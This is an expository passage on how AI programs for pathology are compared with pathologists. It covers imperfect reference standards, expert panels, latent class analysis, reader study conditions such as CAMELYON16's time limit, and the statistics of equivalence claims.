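A majority vote can remove many individual mistakes. If three readers are each right on 90% of slides and err independently, the majority is right on 97.2% (all three are right on 72.9%, and exactly two on another 24.3%). This requires three readings per slide instead of one. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, the three readers may also each give a different answer, leaving no majority.

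The calculation assumes that readers make errors independently, which is often unrealistic. Pathologists have similar training and tend to struggle with the same slides. If a villus cut at a slant looks short to one reader, it may well look short to the other two.

Experts who discuss a slide can correct mistakes that would remain in a majority vote. In Elmore and colleagues' study, one slide contained mostly DCIS with a tiny spot of invasive cancer. Two of the three experts missed the spot when they read the slide alone, so a majority vote would have recorded DCIS. The panel confirmed the invasion when it met.

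Such panels take a lot of experts' time. The three experts each read all 240 slides independently, then held four full-day meetings in person, partly to settle disagreements and partly to prepare teaching material. Before the meetings, they had agreed unanimously on only 180 slides. Their individual diagnoses matched the consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. Even these figures slightly overstate the experts' reliability, because each expert's own opinion helped to form the consensus.

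Elmore and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do. But they tested how much their results depended on the panel. In 17 cases, the experts had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the most common one among the 115 pathologists. The results changed little when the researchers used the most common diagnosis for these cases or excluded them.

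Some machine learning developers have used expert consensus as the right answer. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experienced pathologists read 240 digital breast slides and marked the areas that supported their diagnoses. Over several meetings and webinars, they agreed on a diagnosis for each slide and on 428 marked areas. A program trained on such areas learns where these three pathologists draw the line between atypia and DCIS, and other experts may draw it elsewhere.

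Some panels exclude the slides they cannot agree on. *The Comparative Pathology Workbench* (Wicks, Glinka and colleagues, 2023) describes an online system for viewing and discussing slides, which a group of 13 to 17 pathologists used to audit coeliac biopsies. A smaller group of national experts reviewed the small number of slides that had received sharply different diagnoses, aiming either to reach a consensus on each slide or to exclude it.

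Excluding disputed slides makes the reference standard more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, and a hospital cannot exclude its difficult patients. Suppose that 10 of 100 slides are disputed, and that a program is right on 85 of the 90 clear slides and 5 of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 90% on the full set and 94.4% on the clear slides alone.

### Evidence from other tests

Unlike votes and panels, which combine opinions about the same slide, special stains and blood tests add new evidence, so they can reveal mistakes that every reader of the H&E slide would make. They also cost more because laboratories have to cut and stain more tissue, and researchers have to link each scan to the patient's records. Doctors often order extra tests only for cases they find unclear. If researchers use the results as the reference standard only where they already exist, they won't catch mistakes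 in cases that doctors wrongly thought were clear.

A person still has to interpret a special stain. In *Intestinal Intraepithelial Lymphocyte Cytometric Pattern Is More Accurate than Subepithelial Deposits*, two experienced observers each looked twice at biopsies stained to reveal deposits of coeliac antibodies in the gut. Kappa was 0.79 between the two observers and 0.75 between repeat readings by the same observer. That is substantial agreement, but no better than the four pathologists achieved on ordinary slides in the 2025 study.

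Blood tests don't depend on anyone's reading of tissue, but they can conflict with the biopsy. Of the 58 participants in *Validation of the X-ray microtomography in the assessment of duodenal morphometry*, 19 had untreated coeliac disease, and 18 of those had raised antibodies against tissue transglutaminase. Another six had normal villi but also had coeliac antibodies and a gene variant associated with the disease, a combination doctors call potential coeliac disease.

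Whether "coeliac" is the right answer for these six depends on what the program is supposed to do. If it is supposed to detect tissue damage, it should call their slides normal. If it is supposed to identify everyone who has or may be developing the disease, calling them normal is a miss, even though the slide may show no evidence of disease. Before adding blood results to the reference standard, researchers therefore need to decide whether they are testing how well the program reads slides or how well it diagnoses patients.

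### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference

Suppose a reference standard correctly labels 90 of 100 slides as coeliac or not coeliac. A program that classifies all 100 slides correctly would score only 90% against that standard. It would rank below a program that copied every label in the standard, including the 10 errors, and so scored 100%.

Most programs are neither perfect nor exact copies. If a program is also right on 90 slides, its score depends on how many errors it shares with the reference:

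| Errors shared with the reference | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 (expected if errors are independent) | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% |

When a slide has only two possible answers, the program and the reference always match if both are wrong. If each slide is worth one point, every error they share raises the program's score by two points, because the same two errors on different slides would have caused two mismatches. A program that makes ten errors and shares five of them with the reference therefore scores as well as a perfect program.

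Sensitivity and specificity need a slightly longer calculation. Let *p* be the share of slides that are truly diseased, *Se* and *Sp* the program's true sensitivity and specificity, and *SeR* and *SpR* those of the reference standard. If the program and the reference make errors independently among diseased slides, and also among disease-free slides, then:

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × *Se* × *SeR* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *SpR*)] / [*p* × *SeR* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *SpR*)]

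The bottom line is the share of slides that the reference calls diseased. The top line is the share that both the reference and the program call diseased, whether or not they are right. The formula for specificity has the same form:

apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*) × *Sp* × *SpR* + *p* × (1 − *Se*) × (1 − *SeR*)] / [(1 − *p*) × *SpR* + *p* × (1 − *SeR*)]

When disease is uncommon, a modest error rate in the reference can have a large effect on a program's measured performance. For example, if 140 of 1,000 slides are truly coeliac, close to the proportion in the Edinburgh set, a reference with 90% sensitivity and specificity correctly labels 126 slides as coeliac but also mislabels 86 healthy ones. A perfect program would classify only 126 of these 212 slides as coeliac, so its apparent sensitivity would be 59%. Its apparent specificity would be 98%, because 774 of the 788 slides that the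 reference labels "not coeliac" really are.

In Edinburgh, by contrast, the coeliac program matched the reference diagnosis on 97.5% of scans. If a program's errors are independent of the hospital's, and the hospital does better than guessing on both diseased and disease-free slides, the program's expected score cannot exceed the hospital's own accuracy. So, apart from luck in the sample, either the Edinburgh diagnoses were right at least 97.5% of the time or the program shared some of the hospital's errors. The first is possible, since most of the scans were normal and probably easy to read, but the score alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

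Training and test labels are especially likely to share errors when they come from the same kind of reader. Random mistakes do relatively little harm in training. If pathologists occasionally mislabel a normal slide, the training set still contains many similar slides with the correct label. The network may learn the right pattern but lose points where the test labels contain similar random mistakes, so its score understates its accuracy.

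Systematic mistakes in the labels can make a network look more accurate than it is. Suppose pathologists regularly diagnose coeliac disease when the real cause of the damage is a drug. The network learns to label this kind of damage as coeliac disease, and its answer is scored as correct if the test labels come from pathologists who make the same mistake. Testing at another hospital, as Jaeckle and colleagues did, can reveal habits peculiar to the training hospitals, but not mistakes that pathologists make everywhere.

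### Estimating the truth from disagreement

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that tries to improve on a simple vote when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that every slide belongs to one of two hidden groups, which researchers usually interpret as diseased and disease-free, and that each reader has an unknown sensitivity and specificity. It finds the group sizes, sensitivities and specificities that make the readers' observed answers most likely, then calculates the probability that each slide belongs to the diseased group.

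A reliable reader therefore counts for more than an unreliable one. Suppose half the slides are diseased, reader A has an estimated sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and readers B and C have 60% for both. A calls a slide coeliac and the other two call it normal. If the slide is diseased, the chance of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is disease-free, the chance is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of disease is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, although the majority voted against it.

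The basic version needs at least three readers. If each reader gives one of two answers, three readers can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: each reader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of slides that are diseased. Two readers provide only three numbers, which are too few to estimate five unknowns.

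The basic version also assumes that readers err independently within each group. It can correct for a careless reader, but not for errors that all the readers share. If they all miss the same subtle cases, their agreement leads the analysis to place those slides in the disease-free group.

### What happened when researchers changed the standard

Two studies from radiology tested several reference standards on the same images. They concern chest X-rays, not tissue slides, but the same choices arise.

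In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) compared individual readings, votes and discussion. Six radiologists checked 1,100 X-rays for six findings, including fractures and an enlarged heart. They first read each image alone, then split into two panels of three and discussed their disagreements online.

In the study by Duggan and colleagues, a majority vote was more reproducible than an individual reading for all six findings. Two rounds of discussion settled most disagreements and further improved reproducibility for some findings, including fractures, enlarged hearts and pneumothorax (air leaking into the space around a lung). Discussion was particularly good at reducing missed findings. Researchers might therefore use votes for some findings and discussion only where it helps. But the study measured whether readers and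 panels agreed, so its results do not show how often a panel was right.

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, could check expert opinion against a better standard. They used 50 chest X-rays from patients with pathology-confirmed lung cancer and 50 from people with normal CT scans. Ten radiologists supplied the opinions for five expert standards. Ten others then read the same X-rays with and without help from Lunit's commercial cancer-detection program. One researcher held stock options in Lunit.

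The table shows each standard's sensitivity and specificity against the confirmed diagnoses, followed by the program's and the unaided radiologists' scores under that standard.

| Reference standard | Standard's own sensitivity / specificity | Program's sensitivity / specificity | Radiologists' sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | – | 82.6% / 100% | 66.4% / 94.2% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% / 94.2% | 87.0% / 86.6% | 77.3% / 88.2% |
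| Majority of seven experts | 68.8% / 100% | 94.6% / 85.5% | 83.8% / 87.9% |
| Consensus of two experts | 62.2% / 100% | 97.5% / 83.5% | 84.6% / 84.7% |
| Consensus of three experts | 60.4% / 98.2% | 94.1% / 82.1% | 84.8% / 84.9% |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6% / 100% | 97.4% / 90.0% | 83.2% / 89.6% |

All five expert standards missed more than a quarter of the cancers. X-rays with missed cancers were labeled normal, so a reader who spotted one of these cancers was scored as raising a false alarm. The program raised no false alarms when measured against the confirmed diagnoses, but its specificity fell to between 82% and 90% under the expert standards. Under four of the five, its specificity appeared lower than the radiologists' when it was actually higher.

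The program's apparent sensitivity rose from about 83% to 95% because the experts' majority vote missed the hardest cancers, which were therefore left out of the "diseased" group. The program tended to find and miss the same cancers as the experts. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the formula for apparent sensitivity shows that the figure would have stayed at about 83%, because the majority vote had a specificity of 100%.

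Huh and colleagues tried votes of three, five, seven and nine experts, and adding experts raised sensitivity only from 65.3% to 68.0%. If nine experts each caught 70% of cancers and erred independently, their majority vote would catch about 90%. But eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray, and nearly half were partly hidden by bones or organs, so the experts faced many of the same obstacles.

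The consensus groups missed more cancers than the most experienced expert did alone, which suggests that discussion may not always improve a diagnosis. But this is weak evidence that discussion made the diagnoses worse, because the groups consisted of different people at two hospitals. Latent class analysis came closest to the confirmed diagnoses overall, with an accuracy of 86.3%, but the vote of seven was only two percentage points less accurate.

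The expert standards also understated how much the program helped radiologists. When scored against the confirmed diagnoses, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by 6.4 percentage points with the program's help, and their specificity rose by 3.5. When scored against the majority vote, their sensitivity rose by 2.8 points and their specificity fell slightly.

Huh and colleagues caution against applying these results directly to other tasks. Their set was small, and half of its cases were cancer. Tissue diagnosis also differs from radiology in that radiologists can often check an X-ray against pathology, but there may be no better test for checking a pathologist's own judgement.

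### Accuracy or agreement?

*Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) defines a reference standard as the best available way to establish whether a condition is present, and says that what qualifies depends on professional and regulatory opinion. It can be a widely accepted gold standard or, if none exists, a substitute that correlates strongly with patients' outcomes. Researchers can still compare a program with something weaker, but the paper argues that they should then report "agreement" rather than "accuracy", "sensitivity" or "specificity".

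This rule would prevent some misleading claims, such as the suggestion that the Edinburgh figure of 97.5% shows a potential to outperform pathologists.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because professionals can accept a standard that is not very reproducible. For Jaeckle and colleagues' results on coeliac disease, "agreement with the hospital's diagnosis" is a safer description than "accuracy". They call the duodenal biopsy the gold standard, and many doctors would agree, which seems to permit "accuracy". But the British and European guidelines base the diagnosis on biopsy and antibodies together, and the 13 pathologists often disagreed about the biopsy.

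Some researchers report both accuracy against a reference standard and agreement with experts. De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, tested the chatbot ChatGPT-4o on 90 growths on the surface of the eye, using descriptions and images but not tissue slides. They reported 78.9% accuracy against the original pathology reports and a kappa of 0.58 for agreement with three eye specialists, who had not seen those reports. However, that kappa may instead describe agreement with pathology, because the paper's statistical methods describe kappa as a comparison with the reference standard and the counts against pathology also give a kappa of 0.58.

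### When the patient's later course can decide

Researchers can avoid circular comparisons between readers by using patient outcomes, which do not depend on how anyone read the slide. If two methods give different answers, researchers can test which one better predicts what happens to patients. Following patients can take years, some drop out, and treatment may change the outcome.

Two studies published in *The Lancet Oncology* in August 2026 took this approach to tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs), immune cells that have moved into a tumour. Breast cancer patients with more TILs tend to do better. Pathologists estimate the amount of TILs by eye, and programs can estimate it from a scan.

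The CATALINA study tested two existing programs, without retraining them, on patients with triple-negative breast cancer, a form that lacks the three main targets for drug treatment. The programs did poorly when judged by agreement with pathologists. On 220 slides, their scores correlated only modestly with the pathologists' average score (coefficients of 0.375 to 0.473), accounting for roughly 14–22% of its variation.

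The researchers then compared scores with outcomes in 1,356 patients from seven clinical trials. Patients with higher scores, from either pathologists or programs, tended to survive longer without invasive disease. The hazard ratio was 0.73 for the pathologists' scores and 0.80 for one of the program scores, with overlapping confidence intervals (0.66–0.82 and 0.73–0.89). A ratio below 1 means that patients with higher scores had a lower rate of recurrence and similar events.

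The press release for both studies, Peter MacCallum Cancer Centre's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes*, described the programs as "just as good" as a human pathologist. The news agency Xinhua (2026) repeated this on 30 August. CATALINA supports a slightly weaker claim. Once the analysis included the pathologist's score, the program's score no longer had a statistically significant link with survival. The program could be useful where no pathologist is available, but there was no clear sign that its score added anything to a pathologist's.

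The second study used slides from APHINITY, a trial of the drug pertuzumab in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, whose tumours have high levels of a growth-promoting protein. According to EMJ's *AI Lymphocyte Scoring Refines Breast Cancer Prognosis*, a medical news report on the paper, pathologists' scores were highly reproducible, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). Pathologists and programs agreed less closely, but patients with higher scores tended to have better outcomes under every scoring method.

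An earlier conference abstract by Salgado, Lara Gonzalez and colleagues shows how two methods can select similar numbers of patients but different individuals. Among 2,573 patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, pathologists placed 562 in the high-TIL group and a program placed 625 there. The program's group included 253 patients the pathologists had not selected, so the two groups shared 372 patients, fewer than half of the 815 selected by either method.

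Patient outcomes can help interpret such disagreements. EMJ describes 120 node-positive tumours that pathologists had scored as low in immune cells and a program had scored as high. In these patients, the gap in five-year outcomes between pertuzumab and placebo was wider than in patients whom both methods scored as low. This suggests the program had detected something relevant to treatment. However, the group was small and came from a secondary analysis, and the researchers call for independent validation before routine use.

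The human scores may also be less consistent elsewhere. In *Analysis of computational tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer*, Rijthoven, Aswolinskiy and colleagues cite poor agreement between observers as a reason for developing programs. In the press release, Sherene Loi, who led both August studies, says pathologists' scoring is highly reproducible when they use standardised methods. Different levels of standardisation could explain the contrast.

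Outcomes are a good way to judge TIL scores because the scores are meant to predict them. But outcomes don't show whether the pathologist or the program came closer to the true number of lymphocytes. Two scores could predict survival equally well while measuring somewhat different features of the tumour. To find out which count was more accurate, researchers would need another measurement, such as a careful count on tissue stained to mark lymphocytes.

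The patient's later course is most useful for checking an ordinary diagnosis when the disease has a distinctive outcome that treatment has not altered. If a pathologist calls a biopsy benign and cancer soon appears at the same spot, a second look at the slide may show cancer that the pathologist missed. But the needle may instead have missed the cancer, in which case the pathologist read the slide correctly.

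Outcomes are much less useful for checking diagnoses of DCIS and atypia. Surgeons usually remove DCIS, so nobody learns whether it would have become invasive. Atypia raises the risk of cancer without making it certain, so a woman diagnosed with atypia who never develops cancer was not necessarily misdiagnosed. A woman with a benign biopsy can also develop an unrelated cancer later. With enough patients, researchers could compare how well two sets of diagnoses predict cancer, but they still could not say which diagnosis was right for a particular slide.

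Follow-up can partly confirm a diagnosis of coeliac disease. Antibodies usually fall when patients stop eating gluten, so a fall after the change of diet supports the original diagnosis. In the microtomography study, 2 of 17 treated patients had raised antibodies against tissue transglutaminase, compared with 18 of 19 untreated ones. Feeling better is weaker evidence, since symptoms such as tiredness and diarrhoea can improve for other reasons. If someone with a "normal" biopsy develops clear damage five years later, the pathologist may have missed early disease, or the disease may have started after the biopsy.

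## Which pathologists the system is compared with, and under what conditions

Specialist pathologists may grade prostate cancer every day, while generalists see it occasionally among breast, skin and bowel specimens. A program can be more accurate than the generalists but less accurate than the specialists.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason system. They sort the tumour's growth patterns from 3 (separate glands) to 5 (almost no glands left), and the most common patterns determine a grade group from 1 to 5, which helps doctors choose a treatment. In the study described in *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading*, two urological pathologists, who specialise in the prostate and urinary tract, and two general pathologists separately graded 425 biopsies. Measured against a consensus of four pathologists, the specialists had kappas of 0.90 and 0.91, and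 the generalists had 0.71 and 0.65. (These kappas are quadratically weighted, as is common for Gleason grades, so a disagreement of two grade groups counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.)

A program with a kappa of 0.80 would seem much better than these generalists but mediocre compared with these specialists. The consensus apparently came from the same four pathologists, so all their scores are probably somewhat too high. But the specialists also agreed with each other much more (0.89) than the generalists did (0.69).

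### CAMELYON16 and the two-hour limit

Working conditions can matter as much as expertise. The standard example is CAMELYON16, a competition that ran from November 2015 to November 2016 for programs that find breast cancer that has spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes the cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists have to search millions of cells for clusters that may be less than a millimetre across. According to *A Decade of GigaScience*, this work is so tedious that they can easily miss small clusters, which made it an ideal test case.

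The organisers collected 399 slides, one per patient, from two Dutch hospitals. They gave entrants 270 for training and kept 129 for the test, 49 with cancer and 80 without. They set the reference standard using immunohistochemistry on every slide that was difficult or looked clear on H&E. This let them score pathologists against better evidence than another reading of the same slide. Twenty-three teams submitted 32 programs.

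Eleven pathologists read the 129 test slides under a microscope, with a flexible time limit of two hours. Another pathologist read scans of the slides on a screen with no time limit and marked every cluster of cancer cells.

| Reader | Time for 129 slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program | not recorded | – | – | 0.994 |
| 11 pathologists (mean) | 2 hours (median) | 62.8% | 98.5% | 0.810 |
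| One pathologist, no limit | about 30 hours | 93.8% | 98.7% | 0.966 |

The best program outscored all 11 pathologists on the panel, whose AUCs ranged from 0.738 to 0.884. Its lead over the pathologist who had no time limit was much smaller, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.983–0.999 for the program and 0.927–0.998 for the pathologist). Only seven of the 32 programs were significantly better than the panel, and the weakest had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing.

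The panel missed mostly micrometastases, deposits between 0.2 and 2 millimetres across. The pathologists recognised 92.9% of slides with larger deposits but only 38.3% of slides with micrometastases alone.

Two hours for 129 slides is about 56 seconds each, which critics regard as artificial. *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, a 2023 review, stresses that the programs did not surpass pathologists without the time limit. The organisers acknowledged that the pace did not represent other settings.

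The two-hour limit was chosen partly because four other pathologists had tried the task beforehand, and their results suggested that it was realistic. Nobody had to stop at the limit, and one panel member took three hours. Routine work is also hurried. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* describes a growing shortage of pathologists as cases become more numerous and more complex. No hospital could spend 14 minutes on every slide, as the unhurried pathologist did. Routine reading also produces errors. In one earlier study, expert review changed the lymph node diagnosis in 24% of patients.

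The lack of immunohistochemistry is a stronger objection to the comparison than the time limit. Dutch hospitals must use immunohistochemistry on sentinel nodes that look clear on H&E. A pathologist there can pass quickly over such a slide because an immunohistochemistry section will follow, but in the exercise the reading of the H&E slide was final. The panel's 62.8% sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how many cancers Dutch hospitals miss. The comparison does show that the best program could find small deposits on H&E that pathologists working quickly often overlooked.

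It is unclear how much of the gap between the panel and the unhurried pathologist came from time alone. Only one person worked without a time limit, and that person also used a screen and had to mark every deposit. Giving the same 11 pathologists five minutes per slide would have been a better test of the effect of time.

### Google's Gleason study: better than whom?

Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Improving Gleason Scoring*, compared a Google program with 29 general pathologists, all certified in the United States. The test set held one slide from each of 331 patients whose prostates had been removed. For each slide, one of three urological specialists decided the correct grade group after seeing comments from at least three general pathologists. The researchers merged grade groups 4 and 5, which left four possible answers,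 and set no time limit.

Ten of the 29 pathologists read every slide. The other 19 each read between 40 and 64.

| Reader | Accuracy | p-value for difference from program |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.698 | – |
| Mean of all 29 pathologists | 0.610 | 0.002 |
| Mean of the 10 who read every slide | 0.637 | 0.006 |
| Mean of the other 19 | 0.596 | <0.001 |
| Lowest of the 10 | 0.526 | <0.001 |
| Highest of the 10 | 0.728 | 0.33 |

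The study supports the claim that the program was better than the average general pathologist. It led the average of the 19 pathologists by about 10 percentage points, but led the average of the 10 full readers, whom the researchers had chosen for their speed and availability, by only 6. On slides in grade group 3, the program did worse than the full readers. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 49% for them.

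The study does not establish that the program was as good as the best general pathologists. Two of the ten scored higher than the program, with 0.716 and 0.728, though the top reader's lead amounts to about ten slides and could be due to chance. The program scored higher than the other eight, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of them, so its lead over the rest could also be due to chance.

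The study could not directly test whether the program was "specialist-level", because specialists supplied the reference grades and none was scored as a reader. The nearest evidence comes from patient outcomes. Nagpal and colleagues calculated how well each set of grades ranked patients by how soon their disease returned or progressed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The specialists' grades scored 0.69, the program's 0.65 and the general pathologists' 0.63. The confidence intervals are so wide (0.54–0.76 for the program) that these scores are only weak evidence for that order.

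### Later comparisons in Gleason grading

CAMELYON16 and the Google study are now historical results. Researchers have compared many newer programs with pathologists, mostly on biopsies, which contain less tissue than a removed prostate.

Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, reported that a program from Radboud University outperformed 10 of 15 pathologists. Ström and colleagues compared another program with 23 urological pathologists, and an evidence review, *Low-risk prostate lesions*, gives kappas for both programs. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, tested 15 programs from the PANDA competition against two panels of general pathologists. Most of the readers in *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm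 for prostate cancer detection* were specialists. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, tested three programs on biopsies from Iraq.

| Comparison | Pathologists | Pathologists' kappa | Program's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud | 13 pathologists and 2 trainees | 0.82 (median) | 0.85 |
| Ström | 23 urological pathologists | 0.60–0.73 | 0.62 |
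| PANDA, Dutch biopsies | 13 general pathologists from 8 countries | 0.765 | 0.876 (mean of 15) |
| PANDA, US biopsies | 20 general pathologists from the US | 0.820 | 0.828 (mean of 15) |
| International, one of two slide sets | 11 pathologists, 9 of them specialists | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77 |
| Iraq | 2 general pathologists and 1 specialist | 0.799 (mean) | 0.801 (mean of 3) |

Kappas can't be compared across rows, because the slides differ and some studies measured agreement with a reference while others measured agreement between readers. Within each row, programs usually match or beat general pathologists. Results against specialists are more mixed. Ström's program was near the bottom of the specialists' range, and the one in the international study was near the top.

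The PANDA programs clearly beat the international panel but only equalled the American one (p = 0.53). The two panels read different slides, so these results don't show that the American pathologists were better. The international panel read 70 cases from a hospital that had also supplied training data, which probably helped the programs. The American panel read 237 cases from laboratories that had supplied no training data.

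The programs and the pathologists also made different kinds of error on the American slides, even though their kappas were equal. The programs missed 1.9% of cancers on average, and the pathologists missed 7.3%. But a typical program had a specificity of 75%, compared with 95% for a typical pathologist, so it would have sent many more healthy men's biopsies for further checks.

Muhammad Ali and colleagues describe their programs as "pathologist-level" based on 59 slides that all three pathologists had read. They also call the programs comparable in accuracy to "experienced urological pathologists". Only one of the three was a urological pathologist, and he had six years of experience. The other two were general pathologists with 22 and 15 years of experience, and one of them had a special interest in the prostate.

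In that study, adding one more reader could change whether a program's diagnosis counted as a serious error. One program made five serious errors, such as calling a significant cancer benign, when judged against both general pathologists. The specialist then re-read those slides without knowing the program's or the other pathologists' diagnoses. Judged against his diagnoses, four of the five were not serious errors.

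Even a large panel of specialists may represent a narrow range of opinion. Eminaga, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as Digital Twin of Pathologist*, warn that researchers may recruit experts from a closed circle. Their program had a kappa of 0.70 with an expert panel on biopsies, but 0.44 with six specialists' routine reports on removed prostates. Much of that gap came from a convention about when a minor growth pattern counts towards the grade. Raising the program's threshold from 5% of the tumour to 10% increased the second kappa to 0.64. The group had previously found that pathologists underestimate tumour area by about half, so the program may have been applying the official rule more literally than people do.

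*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) describes substantial progress in Gleason grading over five years, but also frequent drops in performance at new hospitals.

### When one of the readers wrote the answers

*BACH* (Aresta, Araújo and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition to sort small images of breast tissue into four classes: normal, benign, cancer confined to the ducts and lobules (in situ), and invasive cancer. Two experts labelled the images. They could look at other parts of the patient's tissue and use immunohistochemistry for doubtful cases. If they disagreed over whether an image was normal or benign, the organisers discarded it.

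Four pathologists later read the 100 test images with only the information given to the programs. One of them had helped label the images a month earlier.

| Reader | Accuracy, four classes | Accuracy, cancer or not |
|---|---|---|
| Best two programs | 87% | 92% |
| Breast specialist who had labelled the images | 96% | 98% |
| Experienced pathologist | 94% | 96% |
| Breast specialist | 78% | 82% |
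| Experienced pathologist | 73% | 90% |

Including the labeller among the pathologists made the programs look worse than they should have, because the reference standard contained that person's own view of where normal tissue ends and a benign change begins. With the labeller included, the pathologists averaged 85%, two percentage points below the best programs. Without the labeller, they averaged 82%, five points below.

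Discarding the disputed images almost certainly raised the human scores. It probably also raised the programs' scores, because they performed worst on the benign class. Nobody can say which scores rose more, because neither the humans nor the programs were scored on the discarded images.

These results also show that specialty is a poor guide to performance in such a small group. A pathologist without a breast specialty, who had not labelled the images, scored 94%, while a breast specialist scored 78%. The lowest scorer did much better when asked only whether cancer was present, because many of that reader's errors were calling normal tissue benign.

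### What readers lack and gain in a study

Most reader studies remove some of the help that pathologists have at work, and some give them advantages they don't usually have. Anything that lowers the pathologists' scores makes a program look better by comparison.

| Condition in the study | Likely effect on pathologists' scores | Comparison shifts towards |
|---|---|---|
| No special stains | lower | program |
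| No further sections | lower | program |
| No clinical history or blood results | usually lower | program |
| No second opinion | lower | program |
| Tight time limit | lower | program |
| No interruptions or other duties | higher | pathologists |
| Knowing that it is a test | higher or lower | either |

Stains matter most on the hardest slides. Before scoring anyone, Nagpal and colleagues removed 20 slides that a specialist could not grade with confidence. The specialist wanted immunohistochemistry for 13 of them and further sections for four. In the Iraqi study, the specialist would have needed immunohistochemistry to confirm the diagnosis on every slide he re-read. CAMELYON16 readers had only one section per patient, whereas a hospital would examine several levels of each node.

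Clinical information also helps pathologists. The 13 who read duodenal biopsies agreed more often once they had blood results. The PANDA readers had no clinical information and judged single biopsies, whereas pathologists in practice normally see several from the same patient.

A second opinion can correct a diagnosis and teach the pathologist who made it. Nakai, Tanaka and colleagues (2015), in *Review by urological pathologists improves the accuracy of Gleason grading*, studied biopsies from 755 patients and concluded that specialists' reviews made general pathologists' grading more accurate.

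The lack of extra resources or a second opinion distorts some results more than others. In Google's study, the ten pathologists who read all 331 slides each flagged between one and ten of them as needing more resources or a consultation, and excluding those slides changed no reader's accuracy by more than about a percentage point. In the breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues, readers wanted a second opinion on more than a third of their readings, so not having one could have mattered much more.

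A quiet setting should help readers, though none of these studies measured by how much. The effect of knowing they are being tested is harder to predict. Some people take extra care when they expect a score, while others may take less because no patient will suffer from a mistake. Aresta and colleagues suggest that pathologists' diagnoses partly reflect how serious they think the consequences of an error would be, and in a study an error has almost none. Readers may also expect a study to include many diseased slides, which could make them more willing to diagnose disease, raising sensitivity and lowering specificity.

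Withholding additional stains and patient records from pathologists is reasonable when researchers want to compare how well pathologists and the program read an H&E image, since the program also has only the image. A hospital considering replacing a pathologist needs a comparison in which pathologists can order the tests and consult the colleagues they ordinarily rely on.

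## The statistics of showing that a system equals a pathologist

Even a fair comparison can lead to a false claim if researchers treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". The claim in the title of the 2025 coeliac study depends on this inference.

### A p-value of 0.965

Jaeckle and colleagues compared the six agreement figures for pairs of pathologists with the program's four. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally spread out, and got a p-value of 0.965.

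A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really none. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one shows only that the data are compatible with equality, and they may be just as compatible with a sizeable gap. A study with few slides can easily produce a large p-value even when the system and the pathologist differ.

A confidence interval is more useful here because it gives the range of differences that the data leave open. The paper reports the standard deviation of each group of figures (0.066 and 0.050), which is enough to reconstruct a 95% interval:

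standard error = √(0.066² / 6 + 0.050² / 4) = 0.037

half-width of the interval = 2.32 × 0.037 = 0.085

The multiplier is 1.96 in a large sample but 2.32 with only ten figures. The observed difference was 0.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about −8 to +9 points. Pathologists agreed with each other on 90% of slides, so the program's true rate of agreement with them could be as low as 82% or as high as 99%. Under the test's assumptions, the true gap would have had to be about 12 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

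Even this interval is almost certainly too narrow. The t-test treats the ten figures as independent measurements, but they all come from five readers' answers to the same 30 slides. If the program misreads a slide that all four pathologists read correctly, its agreement with each of them falls by one slide in 30, or 3.3 percentage points. Because the four figures fall together, the spread among them, which the t-test uses to estimate uncertainty, stays the same.

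A made-up example shows how much the choice of slides matters. Suppose the four pathologists are unanimous on 24 slides and split three to one on the other six. The program disagrees with them on one of the 24, agrees with the majority on five of the six and agrees with the lone dissenter on one. Average agreement is then 90% both among the pathologists and between them and the program, much as in the real study. If the same pathologists read 30 new slides, the random choice of slides alone would give an interval of about ±8 points. Choosing different pathologists would widen it further.

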